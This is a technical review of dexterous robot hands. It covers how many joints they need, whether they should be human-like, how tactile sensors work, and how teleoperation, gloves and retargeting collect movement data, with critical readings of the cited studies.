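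The first measurement was how much of its range each joint of the hand used. If a joint can bend by 90 degrees and a task bends it by 50, its utilisation is 56%. Nearly every joint scored above 50%, which makes it hard to call any joint idle, but the ratio does not show whether the worker could have managed without it.

The team then looked for joints that move together. A finger's outermost joint typically bends about a third as far as the middle one, and the two angles are closely correlated. Xiaomi treats pairs with a correlation above a threshold such as 0.8 as candidates for sharing a drive. At 0.8, one joint's angle accounts for 64% (0.8²) of the variation in the other's, so a mechanical link would reproduce most of the natural movement but not all. Linking the outermost joint to the middle one in each of the four fingers would leave a human-like hand with 17 joints to drive instead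 of 21.

Xiaomi simulated hands with different numbers of DoF and had them grasp objects repeatedly. Hands with 17 to 21 DoF had a 15% to 38% higher average rate of stable grasps than hands with 6 to 15. The greatest improvement came at 21 DoF, and from 23 upwards the gains slowed markedly. 凤凰网's *小米设计21自由度仿生手* (2026) gives the same figures and also says they come from simulation. Pei calls the study the most explicit evidence on the question and notes that it comes from a vendor, but does not mention that the hands were simulated.

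That omission matters because simulators handle friction and soft contact imperfectly, and a real hand with more joints has more to calibrate and repair. The size of the gain is also uncertain. If a simpler hand succeeds 60% of the time, "15% higher" could mean 69% or 75%, depending on whether Xiaomi means per cent or percentage points. Because the comparison groups hands with 6 to 15 DoF together, it does not show that 17 joints are better than 15.

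The study is also biased towards the human number of joints. People performed all the recorded work, in a factory arranged for human hands, so the recordings contain no movements that would need a 23rd or 30th joint. The study can show which human joints a robot could do without, but it could hardly have shown that a hand with three fingers, or with rotating fingers, would do the work better. Xiaomi had also just built a 21-DoF hand, and Gasgoo notes that the company has not disclosed whether it set the boundaries of the favoured range beforehand or derived them from the data. Even so, the study is a better basis for choosing a number than a competitor's brochure, at least for grasping parts in a car plant.

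### A real hand with its joints locked

In *A Benchmark of Dexterity for Anthropomorphic Robotic Hands*, Liconti, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a physical experiment on the same question. They locked some of the joints of one tendon-driven hand, the ORCA, to create simpler versions. The simplest had only a thumb and index finger, with 5 DoF. The next had three fingers, and another had all five but could not spread them. The full hand could spread its fingers and had 16 DoF.

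An operator wearing a motion-capture glove controlled each version through 18 tasks, 12 for manipulation and six for grasping. In one, the fingers had to wiggle an object past a series of notches while lifting it along a rod. The rods and rails kept the operator from making up for a clumsy hand with the arm. The team scored each attempt with the formula

score = 0.8 × correctness + 0.2 × speed

where correctness is, for example, the share of notches passed, and speed is the average time of six human participants divided by the robot's time. A hand that finishes a task correctly but takes five times as long as a person gets 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84.

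Over 1,140 attempts, average scores rose with the number of joints, but the benefit depended heavily on the task. All four versions did about equally well at operating scissors, unscrewing a plastic screw and pinching. Some other tasks, including using chopsticks, required a thumb or fingers that could move sideways. Every version could grasp the six test objects. A third finger made the grasps much more stable, but going from three fingers to five added little when the fingers could not spread.

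This suggests that where the joints are matters more than how many there are. Pei reports a similar result for another hand, the ISyHand, which was significantly better at turning a cube when its palm could bend than when the palm was fixed. But Liconti and colleagues' experiment stops at 16 DoF, so it cannot confirm Xiaomi's preference for 21. Its scores also depend on the operator and the glove as well as the hand. They fell when the team tracked the operator's fingers with a headset's cameras instead of the glove, although the hand was the same.

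### Thirty-three grasps and a thumb test

Most makers and laboratories rely on two older tests. The first is the GRASP taxonomy, a catalogue of 33 ways people hold an object stably with one hand. Thomas Feix and colleagues, who published it in 2016, sorted the grasps by where the thumb is, which fingers work together as one, and whether the object sits against the palm, between the finger pads or against the side of a finger. In the test, a robot hand has to reproduce each grasp with a suitable object.

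The catalogue helps designers decide which joints to leave out. *Design, Control, and Teleoperation of a Dexterous Robotic Hand* (2026) lists the movements each grasp requires apart from curling the fingers. Thumb opposition is necessary for 22 of the 33 grasps, sideways movement of the index finger for ten, and of the little finger for only four. The hand's designers therefore left out sideways movement of the little finger to keep the hand simple.

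The test no longer works as a ranking, though, because so many hands now pass it. ByteDexter V2, a research hand by TikTok's owner ByteDance, supports all 33 grasps, according to the *GR-Dexter Technical Report* (2025). CRAFT, an open-source hand that costs under $600, also completes all 33. *MIDAS Hand* (2026) reports 32 grasps for a four-fingered hand, which missed only the one that requires a little finger.

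A hand can complete all 33 grasps and still be weak. Pei reports that BiDexHand, an open-source hand with 16 active DoF, does so with an average peak fingertip force of 2.14 newtons, about the weight of 220 grams. It can pass because the test only requires a hand to form each grasp. The test doesn't measure how heavy an object the hand can hold, how quickly it closes or whether it can move from one grasp to the next. Researchers can also choose objects that suit their hand. Liconti and colleagues criticize both the pass-or-fail scoring and the lack of standard objects in an earlier 50-task benchmark that borrowed many of its tasks from the catalogue.

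The second test, published by the French surgeon Adalbert Kapandji in 1986, assesses a patient's thumb without instruments. The patient touches a series of points with the tip of the thumb, first along the side of the index finger, then on each fingertip, then down the little finger and into the palm. The score, from 0 to 10, is the furthest point the thumb reaches.

The Kapandji test still distinguishes between some hands. BiDexHand misses two of the 11 positions because the joint at the base of its thumb does not move far enough. The DexLink hand of Wu and colleagues gets the top score, helped by thumb joints that turn through 365 degrees in total, compared with 302 in a human thumb. Two-thirds of the grasps in the catalogue depend on opposition, so a hand with a poor score may struggle with many of them. But in the test the thumb touches only the hand itself, so a top score doesn't show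 that it can press hard or hold a slippery object.

### Whether the hand should be human-like at all

Xiaomi's study and both standard tests take the human hand as the model. Fabisch, Zai El Amri and colleagues (2025) questioned this approach in *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?* They reviewed 125 papers published between 2019 and 2025 and recorded which kinds of task each of 93 hands had performed. For in-hand manipulation, they also recorded how many of an object's six movements (along and around each of three axes) the hand could control.

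They then calculated rank correlations, where 1 would mean that the more complex of two hands always did better and 0 would mean that complexity made no difference. The first column below covers manipulation in which the object rolls or slides against the fingers.

| Feature of the hand | Correlation with object movements controlled (30–31 hands) | Correlation with kinds of task performed (89–93 hands) |
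| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of fingers | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| DoF | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Number of motors | 0.40 | 0.37 |

Only the correlations in the second column are statistically significant. Fabisch and colleagues conclude that complex hands can do more kinds of task but that in-hand manipulation does not benefit from human-like design. The second conclusion goes further than the table supports, because there are too few data to establish a benefit or rule one out. For motors, the correlation with in-hand manipulation is the higher of the two, and it falls just short of significance in a sample a third of the size. But when the team counted every paper separately instead of combining papers on the same hand, the in-hand correlations dropped almost to zero.

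The review's individual examples are more persuasive. A gripper with two fingers and one motor controlled three of an object's six movements by pushing it against its surroundings. Hands with three or four fingers and only four motors controlled all six. None of these had a human-like layout, which proves that in-hand manipulation does not require one. But the review records only whether a hand controlled a movement, not how far or how well, so such hands might still be worse with a pen than with a test block. Fabisch and colleagues acknowledge that researchers rarely pushed complex hands to their limits and that most studies showed control of only one to three movements. The review's search also ended in May 2025, before many of today's 20-DoF hands came out.

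Direct comparisons on identical hardware are rare. Ribadeneira, Shang and Chin (2026), in *ORBIT*, built a hand whose three fingers travel around a circular palm and can change layout in under a second. The hand squeezed a small sphere with 2.0 N when two neighbouring fingers faced an offset thumb, as in a human hand, and with 1.6 N when the fingers were evenly spaced. The human-like layout also did best with unevenly weighted objects such as a pan and a drill. But the hand could unscrew a jar lid by moving its fingers around the palm, a motion no human-like hand can make. The study was a small pilot with three force readings per layout, and it did not test the value of a fourth or fifth finger.

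Caixin's *The Misguided Quest for a Human-Like Robot Hand* (2025) makes an economic case against copying the human hand. The commentary draws on Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, who has told investors in humanoids that they are wasting their money. It argues that better performance usually raises costs or reduces reliability, and that specialised tools do most industrial jobs more cheaply. Surgery, research and rescue work are possible exceptions.

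Past competitions support Caixin's view. Fabisch and colleagues note that 15 of the 25 teams in the DARPA Robotics Challenge, an American contest for disaster robots, used simple hands with three or four fingers and fewer motors than joints. None of the other ten used a fully motorised human-like hand. A robot with a suction device won the first Amazon Picking Challenge. Both contests were about a decade ago, when hands with 20 motors were fragile laboratory equipment, so they are weaker evidence about the hands on sale now.

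Gasgoo's *Interview with Zhaowei's Chen Yidong* (2026), an article promoting the hand maker, concedes that simple grippers are sufficient for fixed loading and for sorting standard materials. It says dexterous hands are needed for work such as inserting cables and precision assembly, and later in homes, where objects vary and nobody can prepare a workstation. Chen, who runs Zhaowei's hand business, also says the first goal of a hand is to look good, which would be a reason to give it five fingers. A specialised tool pays off when a robot does the same job all day. If the robot has to switch between many jobs, the cost of buying and changing tools grows. Neither Xiaomi's grasp rates nor the old competitions show at what point a dexterous hand becomes cheaper.

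People designed the world's tools for hands like their own, as defenders of the human shape usually point out, but many tools can be used with only part of a hand. In Liconti and colleagues' experiment, a thumb and one finger worked the scissors about as well as the full hand. Fabisch and colleagues cite a three-fingered hand that can grasp tools in the way needed to use them.

A stronger argument, made by Pei, is that a hand with human-like joints and similarly placed cameras can be trained on recordings of people with little error in converting the movements. The review of 125 papers did not examine this advantage, which matters more as companies train on human recordings. There is some evidence that more human-like robots learn more from such recordings. The same argument counts against the 47-movement hand, because no recording of a person shows how to use a finger that spins. Pei expects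 two kinds of hand to persist, one with 6 to 12 DoF for fast industrial grasping and one with 20 to 22 for research, data collection and general-purpose humanoids.

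## How robot hands sense touch

Most robots still handle objects by sight, but the fingers cover the object as they close around it, when the robot most needs to see it. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 learning methods, lists this among the field's basic difficulties. Touch can make up for some of what the camera misses. Pei cites a system that combined vision and touch and tracked a held object up to 94% better than vision alone when the hand hid much of it. One robot in Abuelsamen's survey rotated objects without a camera, using only 16 touch sensors on its palm and fingers, each of which detected only whether there was contact.

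Force is harder to see than position. A fingertip pressing on a glass with 5 newtons looks almost the same as one pressing with 2. In *Multifingered force-aware control for humanoid robots*, Marra, Caddeo and colleagues (2026) note that external cameras cannot measure contact forces reliably.

### Friction and slip

Suppose a thumb and an index finger pinch an object from opposite sides, each pressing with a force N. Friction at each fingertip can hold up at most μN, where μ is again the coefficient of friction. The two fingertips share the weight, so the object stays in place if

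2μN ≥ mg, or N ≥ mg ÷ (2μ)

Here m is the object's mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². A 200-gram object weighs 1.96 N, so each finger must press with about 2 N if μ is 0.5. If the surface is wet or polished and μ is only 0.2, each finger must press with 4.9 N. If the arm also lifts the object with an acceleration of 5 m/s², the fingers must support m(g + 5), and the force needed from each finger at the same μ of 0.2 rises to 7.4 N.

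Always applying 7.4 N would crush a paper cup and produce about 14 times as much heat in the finger motors as a 2 N grip. It is better to grip lightly and tighten when the object starts to slip, but the hand has very little time to do this. If each finger presses with 2 N and μ is 0.2, friction supports 0.8 N of the 1.96 N weight, and the rest accelerates the object downwards at 5.8 m/s². The object slides 3 mm in the 33 milliseconds between two frames of an ordinary camera and nearly 3 cm in a tenth of a second, which is more than the length of a fingertip.

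Detecting slip before the whole object moves is safer. The edges of a soft fingertip start to slide while the centre still sticks, and this deforms the skin in a way that warns people of a slip. A sensor that measures both sideways and pressing force can also warn of slip, because the object slides when the ratio of sideways to pressing force reaches the coefficient of friction, μ. But the controller has to know μ, usually from an earlier slip. Sliding also causes small vibrations, which a fast enough sensor can detect.

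### Four ways to build a sensitive skin

An artificial skin consists of many sensing points, called taxels, like the pixels of an image. In a resistive skin, pressure changes the resistance of a thin layer, typically by squeezing conductive particles closer together. Electrodes run in rows on one side of the layer and in columns on the other, and the electronics measure the resistance at each crossing in turn. According to Pei, such skins are the usual choice for mass production because they are cheap, fast and simple. They can also be coarse, as in the two fabric gloves used in *Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation* (Han, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which had only 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 taxels on each fingertip. Most resistive skins measure only pressure at right angles to the surface, and their readings tend to drift as the material warms up or wears.

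Chen and Qin built two kinds of sensor into the soft fingers of their tendon-driven hand. Strain gauges change resistance as they stretch and keep responding to a constant force, while a piezoelectric film produces a voltage only when the force is changing. These roles are much like those of the slowly adapting and fast-adapting nerve fibres in human skin. The hand reads the film 1,000 times a second, fast enough to detect taps and sliding. When the hand picked up a bottle, the film responded mainly as the grip formed, as the bottle moved and at release, while the strain gauges followed the slower changes in load. However, the hand could not determine the direction of a force, so a tighter grip and a heavier bottle can produce the same reading.

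A capacitive skin has two layers of electrodes with a soft insulator between them. Each pair of electrodes stores an electric charge, and its capacitance is

C = εA ÷ d

where A is the area of the electrodes, d is the gap between them and ε is a property of the insulator. If a touch squeezes a gap of 0.3 mm to 0.27 mm, the capacitance rises by 11%. This makes the skin sensitive to light touches, but water, metal or another finger nearby can also change the capacitance, so the wiring needs careful shielding.

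Magnetic skins usually contain small magnets or magnetic particles in a soft layer above a grid of Hall sensors, chips that measure magnetic fields. When something pushes or drags the surface, the magnets move and the field changes in three directions, so one taxel can measure both pressure and sideways force. The Chinese firm PaXini uses this method. Researchers can make the soft layer cheaply. Pei describes a 3D-printed version, with magnets costing less than $5, that detected slip on unfamiliar objects with 95% accuracy. Finished commercial sensors, however, cost about $5,000 per hand.

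Marra and colleagues tested a custom version of Xela's magnetic sensors, designed for the hand of the humanoid robot ergoCub, with five sensing points (taxels) on each fingertip. A robot repeatedly pressed a probe into a fingertip for five seconds and then let it rest for five seconds, with the position controlled to 0.01 mm. At about 2 N the readings were consistent. At 4 N and 6 N they depended increasingly on the previous presses (hysteresis), because the soft material had not fully recovered. Different fingertips of the same model gave different readings for the same movement. Gravity also shifted the magnets, so turning the hand upside down changed the readings even though nothing was touching it. A controller that used the raw readings could therefore tighten the hand's grip because the wrist had turned.

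The fourth type is the visuo-tactile sensor, a fingertip with a small camera behind a soft, lit gel. An object pressing into the gel changes how its inner surface reflects the light. Software works out the slope of the surface at each pixel from the brightness, then adds up the slopes to reconstruct the shape of the dent. Marks on the gel can show how far it has moved sideways. These sensors have the highest resolution, and Digit 360, a research fingertip, can resolve features of 7 micrometres. However, they are bulky, their cameras are hard to fit behind curved surfaces, and covering more than the fingertips is expensive. They also produce a lot of data. The Sharpa Wave records a map of 240 × 240 points from each fingertip 30 times a second, or 8.6 million values a second for five fingers. Even at 30 images a second, the object in the earlier example slides 3 mm between images.

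Makers increasingly combine types of touch sensor, putting cameras in the fingertips and a cheaper sensing skin on the palm. Pei lists the following figures, which come from the makers.

| Hand | Touch sensing |
| --- | --- |
| Xiaomi, 21 DoF | 1,500 taxels |
| PaXini DexH13 | 1,140 Hall-effect cells |
| AGILINK OmniHand 3 Ultra-M | 5 visuo-tactile fingertips and over 300 palm taxels |
| BrainCo Revo 3 | Visuo-tactile fingertips and full palm coverage |
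| Figure 03 (US) | Detects about 3 grams of force at the fingertip |
| Sanctuary AI (Canada) | Detects 5 millinewtons, about half a gram, using air pressure |

Xiaomi's 1,500 taxels are less than a tenth of the roughly 17,000 touch fibres on the palm side of a human hand. But speed, the ability to detect the direction of a force, and whether identical taxels give the same reading may matter more for control than the number of taxels.

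### The F-TAC Hand

Researchers in Beijing and London greatly advanced high-resolution touch with the F-TAC Hand, which has 17 visuo-tactile sensors in its fingers and palm. The sensors cover 70% of the palm side at a resolution of 0.1 mm. This gives the hand 10,000 camera pixels per square centimetre, compared with about 250 touch fibres in the same area of a human fingertip. *Embedding high-resolution touch across robotic hands enables adaptive human-like grasping* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the hand and was published in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025 after appearing as a preprint in 2024.

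To save space, the team made the sensor housings serve as the bones of the hand. The hand is about the size of an adult's, at 194 mm from wrist to middle fingertip, and can still form all 33 grasps in the standard catalogue and get the top score in the Kapandji thumb test. Most of its 15 degrees of freedom are coupled, with one cable curling each finger and one more drive moving the thumb across the palm.

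Zhao and colleagues tested the hand by having it pick up a second object while still holding the first. A program planned both grasps on the assumption that the first object would sit exactly where intended. After the first grasp, the software used touch to estimate how the object actually lay in the hand, then checked whether it would bump into the second object. The team ran ten trials with each of 60 combinations of objects. The planned grasps were free of collisions, but small errors in positioning led to a collision in 46.5% of the 600 trials. When the software could use the touch readings to choose a different grasp, the hand succeeded with the second object significantly more often.

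The statistical tests for the collision rate and for the improvement give the same result (t = 11.8). This would happen if adaptation prevented every collision, but it also suggests that the two tests count the same finding twice. The experiment compared the F-TAC Hand with and without its sensor data. The result is strong evidence that a robot should check what it is holding, but it cannot show that the check requires a resolution of 0.1 mm. Han and colleagues reduced each Sharpa fingertip's map from 57,600 points to 96 and could still locate the centre of contact to within 0.12 mm.

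### Doing without most of the sensors

Every sensor needs wiring, calibration and space. In *Data-Driven Optimization of Tactile Sensor Configurations for Efficient Dexterous Manipulation*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how many a hand can do without. They simulated a Shadow hand with 92 on/off touch sensors and trained policies by trial and error to turn a block to a target position. Then they reduced the number of sensors in stages, training new policies each time. They first removed the 30 sensors on the back of the hand, which objects hardly ever touched. Next they merged neighbouring sensors that nearly always switched on together, which cut another 23. Finally they removed ten sensors at the finger joints and merged most of those in the palm. With the remaining 21 sensors, the hand kept 93.1% of its original performance.

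That figure overstates the smaller set's value, because a hand with no touch sensors still kept 67.3% of the full hand's performance. Touch therefore contributed about 33 percentage points, and the 21 sensors preserved 26 of them, or 79%. On a five-sided prism that the policies had not been trained on, the 21-sensor hand kept only 73.5% of the full hand's performance.

Some of the differences may also be due to chance. The hands with 62 and 39 sensors scored about 86%, worse than the hand with 21. The 30 sensors that the team removed first were almost always off, so it is hard to see why removing them would lower performance by 14 points. Guo and colleagues trained each version three times, and the results of this kind of training often vary widely between runs.

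They also estimated the value of each remaining sensor by training policies with 20 more sensor combinations. All four sensors on the middle finger appeared to hurt performance, perhaps because that finger mostly supports the object and its contacts have little to do with the task. The estimates use only 22 combinations for 21 sensors, so the exact ranking is doubtful. But a hand with only the 14 sensors that appeared useful did about as well as the one with 21. On two other simulated hands, the same selection kept about 95% of the 21-sensor performance.

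The sensors in this study were either on or off, so it provides little evidence about slip or a gentle grip. In simulations by Han and colleagues, a hand never balanced a ball with on/off sensors but succeeded in 32% of attempts with graded readings. For spinning a pen, on/off sensors did better on average, though the results varied enormously between training runs. Pei finds the evidence on resolution mixed and suggests that the resolution needed depends on the task. Coarse touch over a large area may be enough for holding and turning an object, while detecting slip, feeling texture and inserting small parts probably need finer sensors at the fingertips.

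### 500 hours of touch

Few of the videos that robot developers collect include touch data, and most datasets with touch data contain less than 30 hours of recordings. *TouchScale* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 500 hours of about 20 people handling more than 1,500 objects in kitchens, laboratories, offices and other settings. Each person wore cameras on the head and both wrists, and gloves with 880 taxels per hand. The taxels are 1.5 mm wide and measure pressure from 0.2 to 30 N per square centimetre up to 100 times a second, but they do not measure sideways force.

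To find broken sensors, the team had an AI model identify, from the wrist video alone, which fingers were touching something. The team rejected a recording if the video clearly showed several fingers gripping an object but their taxels registered no contact throughout. If only one finger had this mismatch, a person reviewed the recording, because contact by a single finger can be hard to judge from video, which is also why the gloves are needed.

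The team then used the recordings to train part of an existing robot policy that takes in touch readings, images and instructions. This part learned to predict from the current images and touch readings how the touch readings would change over the next 50 frames, a little under two seconds. It did not learn any hand movements from the recordings. The team then trained the whole policy on 50 teleoperated demonstrations of each of four tasks, using a robot arm with a BrainCo Revo 2 hand in a touch-sensing glove. They trained the comparison policy on the same demonstrations without first training it on the recordings. Each policy attempted each task 20 times.

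| Task | Without TouchScale | With TouchScale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picking out the soft object | 10% | 60% |
| Moving a bottle cap to a container | 40% | 70% |
| Moving a test tube | 30% | 60% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 10% | 40% |
| Average | 22.5% | 57.5% |

The average corresponds to 46 successes in 80 attempts instead of 18, too large a difference to be chance. The cause is less clear. The comparison policy received no extra training, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the touch readings and how much from 500 more hours of experience with hands and objects. If better touch prediction were the reason, the policy should choose better movements when it predicts touch well. Li and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the two, 0.119, and say the role of the predictions remains an open question.

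More data helped, at least up to a point. The robot succeeded in 30% of attempts with a fifth of the recordings, 50% with three fifths and 57.5% with all of them. The last increase was six more successes in 80 attempts, which could be chance.

Another experiment tested whether a model trained on TouchScale could predict touch from video when the person wore a different glove. Because the two gloves have different taxels, the team compared predicted and measured contact over 12 regions of the hand, such as the thumb tip and the palm. The score for each region was the time when the prediction and the glove both showed contact, divided by the time when either did. With all 500 hours of training data, the model averaged 0.383 across the regions, where 1 would be a perfect match.

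The change of glove explains only part of that weakness. A version trained on only 16 hours was wrong more often than right even with the original glove, scoring 0.422 on new recordings, and its score fell to 0.181 with the other glove. Inferring contact from video is hard whatever the sensor, which is a good reason to measure touch directly.

### The lack of a common format

Touch sensors have no common data format, whereas cameras all record a grid of colours, so software developed with one camera can use photographs from another. TouchScale's glove has 880 taxels per hand, while the processed data from two other gloves have 217 and 137, in different places. Some sensors report one number per taxel and others three. Sensors also differ in speed, in the range of forces they measure and in what their numbers represent, which may be a resistance, a magnetic field or the depth of a dent. Marra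 and colleagues' tests show that even two sensors of the same model can give different readings for the same contact. If a company changes its sensor supplier, its policies may therefore stop working properly and its old recordings may be of little use.

The simplest solution is to use the same sensor everywhere. *Spark-0* (2026) collected 1,000 hours of touch data with gloves that also fit its robot hand, so the person and the robot produce readings in the same format. This works well for one laboratory but does not make that laboratory's data useful for a hand with built-in sensors.

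Other teams convert the sensor readings into images or forces. *TouchWorld* (2026) turned pressure maps from human gloves and robot hands into images, then trained an image model on the human data and adapted it with ten hours of robot demonstrations. Marra and colleagues pressed a probe against each fingertip while a precise instrument measured the force, and trained a small neural network to estimate that force from the fingertip's magnetic readings. Using these estimates, their humanoid tilted a tray to keep five different objects balanced in 82.7% of trials. In principle the same controller would work with any sensor that yields a force in newtons, but every fingertip needs its own calibration.

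Han and colleagues at the robotics company Robbyant made the largest attempt so far to create a shared format. They trained their model, LingBot-Touch, on about 5,000 hours of data from resistive, magnetic and visuo-tactile sensors. Two thirds of the data came from gloves and the rest from remotely controlled robot hands. The team placed every taxel at its position on a standard fingertip and scaled all readings to the same range. During training, they hid 80% of the taxels, and the model used the rest to predict a summary of what the hidden ones were sensing. They also shifted the taxels' positions slightly at random so that the model would not memorise each sensor's layout.

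They then tried four robot policies on 26 tasks with two kinds of hand. Without touch, the policies succeeded in 22% to 48% of attempts on average. Adding raw touch readings raised success rates by 7 to 11 percentage points, and adding readings processed by LingBot-Touch raised them by 14 to 25. Most of the large gains came in tasks with a step that a camera cannot judge. One policy closed a zipper in 11% of attempts without touch and 55% with LingBot-Touch, apparently because the touch readings showed whether the slider had engaged.

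Raw readings made performance worse in 22 of the 104 combinations of task and policy. One policy's success rate at moving an egg fell from 65% to 29%. Han and colleagues suggest that a few hundred demonstrations are too few for a policy to learn to interpret an unfamiliar sensor, and that the sensor's readings interfere with its use of visual input. Even with processed readings, only two policies got better at moving the egg, by about 15 points, while one hardly changed and one got worse.

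One of the two hands, the XHand1, used a model of sensor that was not in the training data. Raw readings hardly helped on this hand, but LingBot-Touch still added 14 to 25 points. The XHand1's sensors are magnetic, like those in some of the training gloves, so the result shows transfer to a new model of sensor but not to a new type.

In further tests, adding data from other sensor types to 228 hours of magnetic recordings cut the average error in estimating force on the XHand1 from 4.3 N to 2.5 N. But with 1,000 hours of training data in total, a model trained only on magnetic data located the centre of contact to within 0.33 mm, while one trained on the mixture was off by 1.12 mm. Recordings from a cheap glove can therefore teach a model a good deal about how hard a different hand is pressing, but less about exactly where. The training data excludes capacitive sensors because the available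 recordings were too poor. The shared format also focuses on the fingertips, so it does not yet properly cover the palm sensors that AGILINK and BrainCo advertise.

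## How movement data are collected

A written instruction such as "unscrew the cap" leaves out almost everything a robot hand needs to carry it out. If a hand has 20 active joints and its controller sends each of them a new target 30 times a second, a ten-second task takes 6,000 targets. The right targets depend on the size of the bottle and the tightness of the cap.

Online videos show people doing nearly everything with their hands, but *DexWild* (Tao, Srirama and colleagues, 2025) reports that software for locating hands in such videos is too noisy to recover detailed finger positions. The videos also aren't divided into separate attempts at a task, which makes them awkward for training. *RynnVLA-Latent* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that human videos come without robot commands. A policy can learn from them how the picture changes when somebody turns a key, but not which motor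 commands would make a robot turn it.

Cameras do not record force, and they often cannot see the hand. When a hand reaches into a bag, for example, a glove with a pressure-sensing grid can still record which parts of the hand are pressing and how hard (University of Washington, 2026).

Ordinary video also misses fast motion. A recording can capture vibrations only up to half its frame rate, so video at 30 frames a second misses anything faster than 15 cycles a second. *T-800* (2026) describes a glove whose 18 motion sensors take 800 readings a second, and reports that a substantial part of skilled hand motion lies above 100 cycles a second. Robots may not need this detail, since a hand that receives 20 or 30 commands a second could not reproduce it.

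Developers therefore make their own recordings. Recordings that more closely match what the robot will sense and do are easier to use but cost more per hour.

### Teleoperation

During teleoperation, the robot records its camera images and joint sensor readings along with every command it receives. A policy for the same robot can train directly on these recordings because it will later receive the same kinds of images and readings as input.

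The operator's finger movements can reach the robot in several ways. One is a headset such as Apple's Vision Pro, which films the operator's hands and estimates where the joints are. This is cheap, but the estimated positions jitter when fingers hide one another from the cameras. In one user study that Pei cites, people using a camera-based system never managed to wipe a whiteboard or type.

Electromagnetic gloves avoid this because small receivers on the fingers sense a magnetic field that passes through the hand. MANUS advertises that its *Metagloves Pro Haptic* tracks 25 degrees of freedom with millimetre-level accuracy. The glove also vibrates to signal contact. However, nearby metal and motors, including those in a robot hand, distort the field. A third option is an exoskeleton, a frame worn on the hand, with joints that match the robot's. It gives precise control, but usually of only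 one model of robot hand.

Most operators cannot feel what the robot is touching, whatever device they use. In a test with nine participants, adding vibration feedback for each finger raised success rates by 2 to 16 percentage points, depending on the task. Pei found no large study showing that vibration feedback to several fingers also leads to better policies.

Tao and colleagues found that people teleoperating a robot arm and hand recorded an average of 43 demonstrations an hour across five tasks, while people wearing a glove and using their own hands recorded 201. Besides the missing sense of touch, the team attributes the slower pace to the time it takes to put objects back after each attempt, which often requires a second person, and to move heavy robots to each new location.

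Pei cites rough industry estimates, drawn from secondary sources, that teleoperation in China costs 500 to 1,000 yuan (about $75 to $150) an hour. If a task such as packing groceries needs 300 hours of recordings, those recordings would cost 150,000 to 300,000 yuan, and the next task would need its own.

Some developers reduce the operator's work by having software control the fingers. In one system, a person guides the arm in virtual reality while a trained policy uses touch to close the hand. It succeeded in 90% of grasps, including those of unfamiliar objects. But a new policy trained on data collected this way can learn little about finger movements that the first policy couldn't already make.

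### Retargeting

A human hand and a robot hand have different proportions and joint limits, so copying the angle of each human joint would put the robot's fingertips in the wrong places. Retargeting converts human hand motion into commands for the robot's joints. The usual method chooses the joint angles that bring the robot's fingertips as close as possible to the person's, after scaling for hand size. For each frame, a program looks for the joint angles q that minimise

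cost(q) = Σᵢ |fᵢ(q) − s × hᵢ|² + λ|q − q_prev|²

Here hᵢ is the measured position of the person's fingertip i, s is the scale factor, and fᵢ(q) is where the robot's fingertip would be at joint angles q. The program only considers angles that the joints can reach. The second term keeps the motion smooth by penalising large changes from the previous frame's angles, q_prev. A finger can often reach nearly the same point in two postures, and without this term it might jump between them. If the term's weight λ is too large, the robot lags behind the person.

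Suppose a person pinches a sheet of paper between thumb and index finger, 50 mm from the base of the thumb. The robot's hand is 20% larger, so s is 1.2 and its fingertips should meet 60 mm from the base of its thumb. The index finger can get there, but the thumb reaches only 50 mm. Ignoring smoothness, the best the program can do is point the thumb straight at the target, which leaves an error of 10 mm and a squared error of 10² = 100.

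The fingertips are now 10 mm apart, so the paper falls. The index finger could move back 10 mm to meet the thumb, but then both fingertips would be 10 mm off target and the error score would rise to 200, so the program selects the failed pinch.

One remedy is to add a term for the gap between the two fingertips, which was zero in the human pinch. If this term is 9 × gap², leaving the gap open gives a total of 100 + 900 = 1,000. The total is lowest when the index finger moves back 9 mm, which gives 100 + 81 + 9 = 190. The remaining gap is 1 mm, still too wide for paper, so the programmer has to raise the weight above 9 or make the fingertips aim slightly past each other. The distance they aim past each other determines how hard they press, and the recorded positions contain no information about force.

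Newer methods are designed to preserve contacts as well as positions. Pei describes one, TopoRetarget, that represents the hand and object as a single mesh and is designed to preserve the mesh's shape when a robot hand replaces the human one. Policies guided by the resulting motions spun a pen in 87.5% of attempts, compared with 46.9% for the earlier method. Another method, ResPilot, learns a correction for each operator from 24 poses, which takes about four and a half minutes. The correction extended the robot fingertips' reach enough to allow finger gaiting.

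No method can reproduce human motion completely. Abuelsamen notes that a human movement may be physically impossible for the robot, because its fingers differ from human fingers in strength and weight as well as length.

### Wearing the robot's hand

Another way to avoid the problem is for the operator to wear the robot's hand while recording. *RealDexUMI* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 680-gram device of this kind, built by a team that includes two LinkerBot employees. The operator's fingers press a set of levers, which a ring holds against the palm. A magnetic sensor measures the angle of each lever, and each of the six readings sets the target for one of the hand's six motors. Only the robot's fingers touch the object. A camera in the hand records images, fingertip sensors record pressure, and a tracker records the hand's movement through space. For deployment, the team attaches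 the same hand to a robot arm.

The robot therefore gets the same view, the same touch readings and the same kind of commands as in the recordings. The team trained policies on 200 demonstrations of each of eight tasks, including inserting a plug, picking up tea with tweezers and moving an egg from a carton to a pot. The robot attempted each task 20 times and succeeded in 142 of the 160 attempts, or 88.75%.

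Without touch readings, the average success rate fell to 70%. The rate for the plug task fell most, from 85% to 45%, presumably because a camera can hardly show whether the prongs are in the holes. The robot always succeeded at picking up two objects in succession, with or without touch readings.

In another test, Xu and colleagues trained the policies to imitate the positions the fingers reached instead of the operator's commands. The two differ when a finger is squeezing something, because the operator is commanding the finger to keep closing while the object holds it still. A policy that copies only the positions closes the fingers until they touch the object, but doesn't squeeze it. The success rate fell to 51.25%, lower than without touch. Ordinary gloves and videos have the same weakness, since they record where a person's fingers were but not how hard they pressed.

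The 88.75% success rate also depends partly on the learning method. A second method, which the team tuned less carefully, succeeded in only 63.75% of attempts after training on the same recordings.

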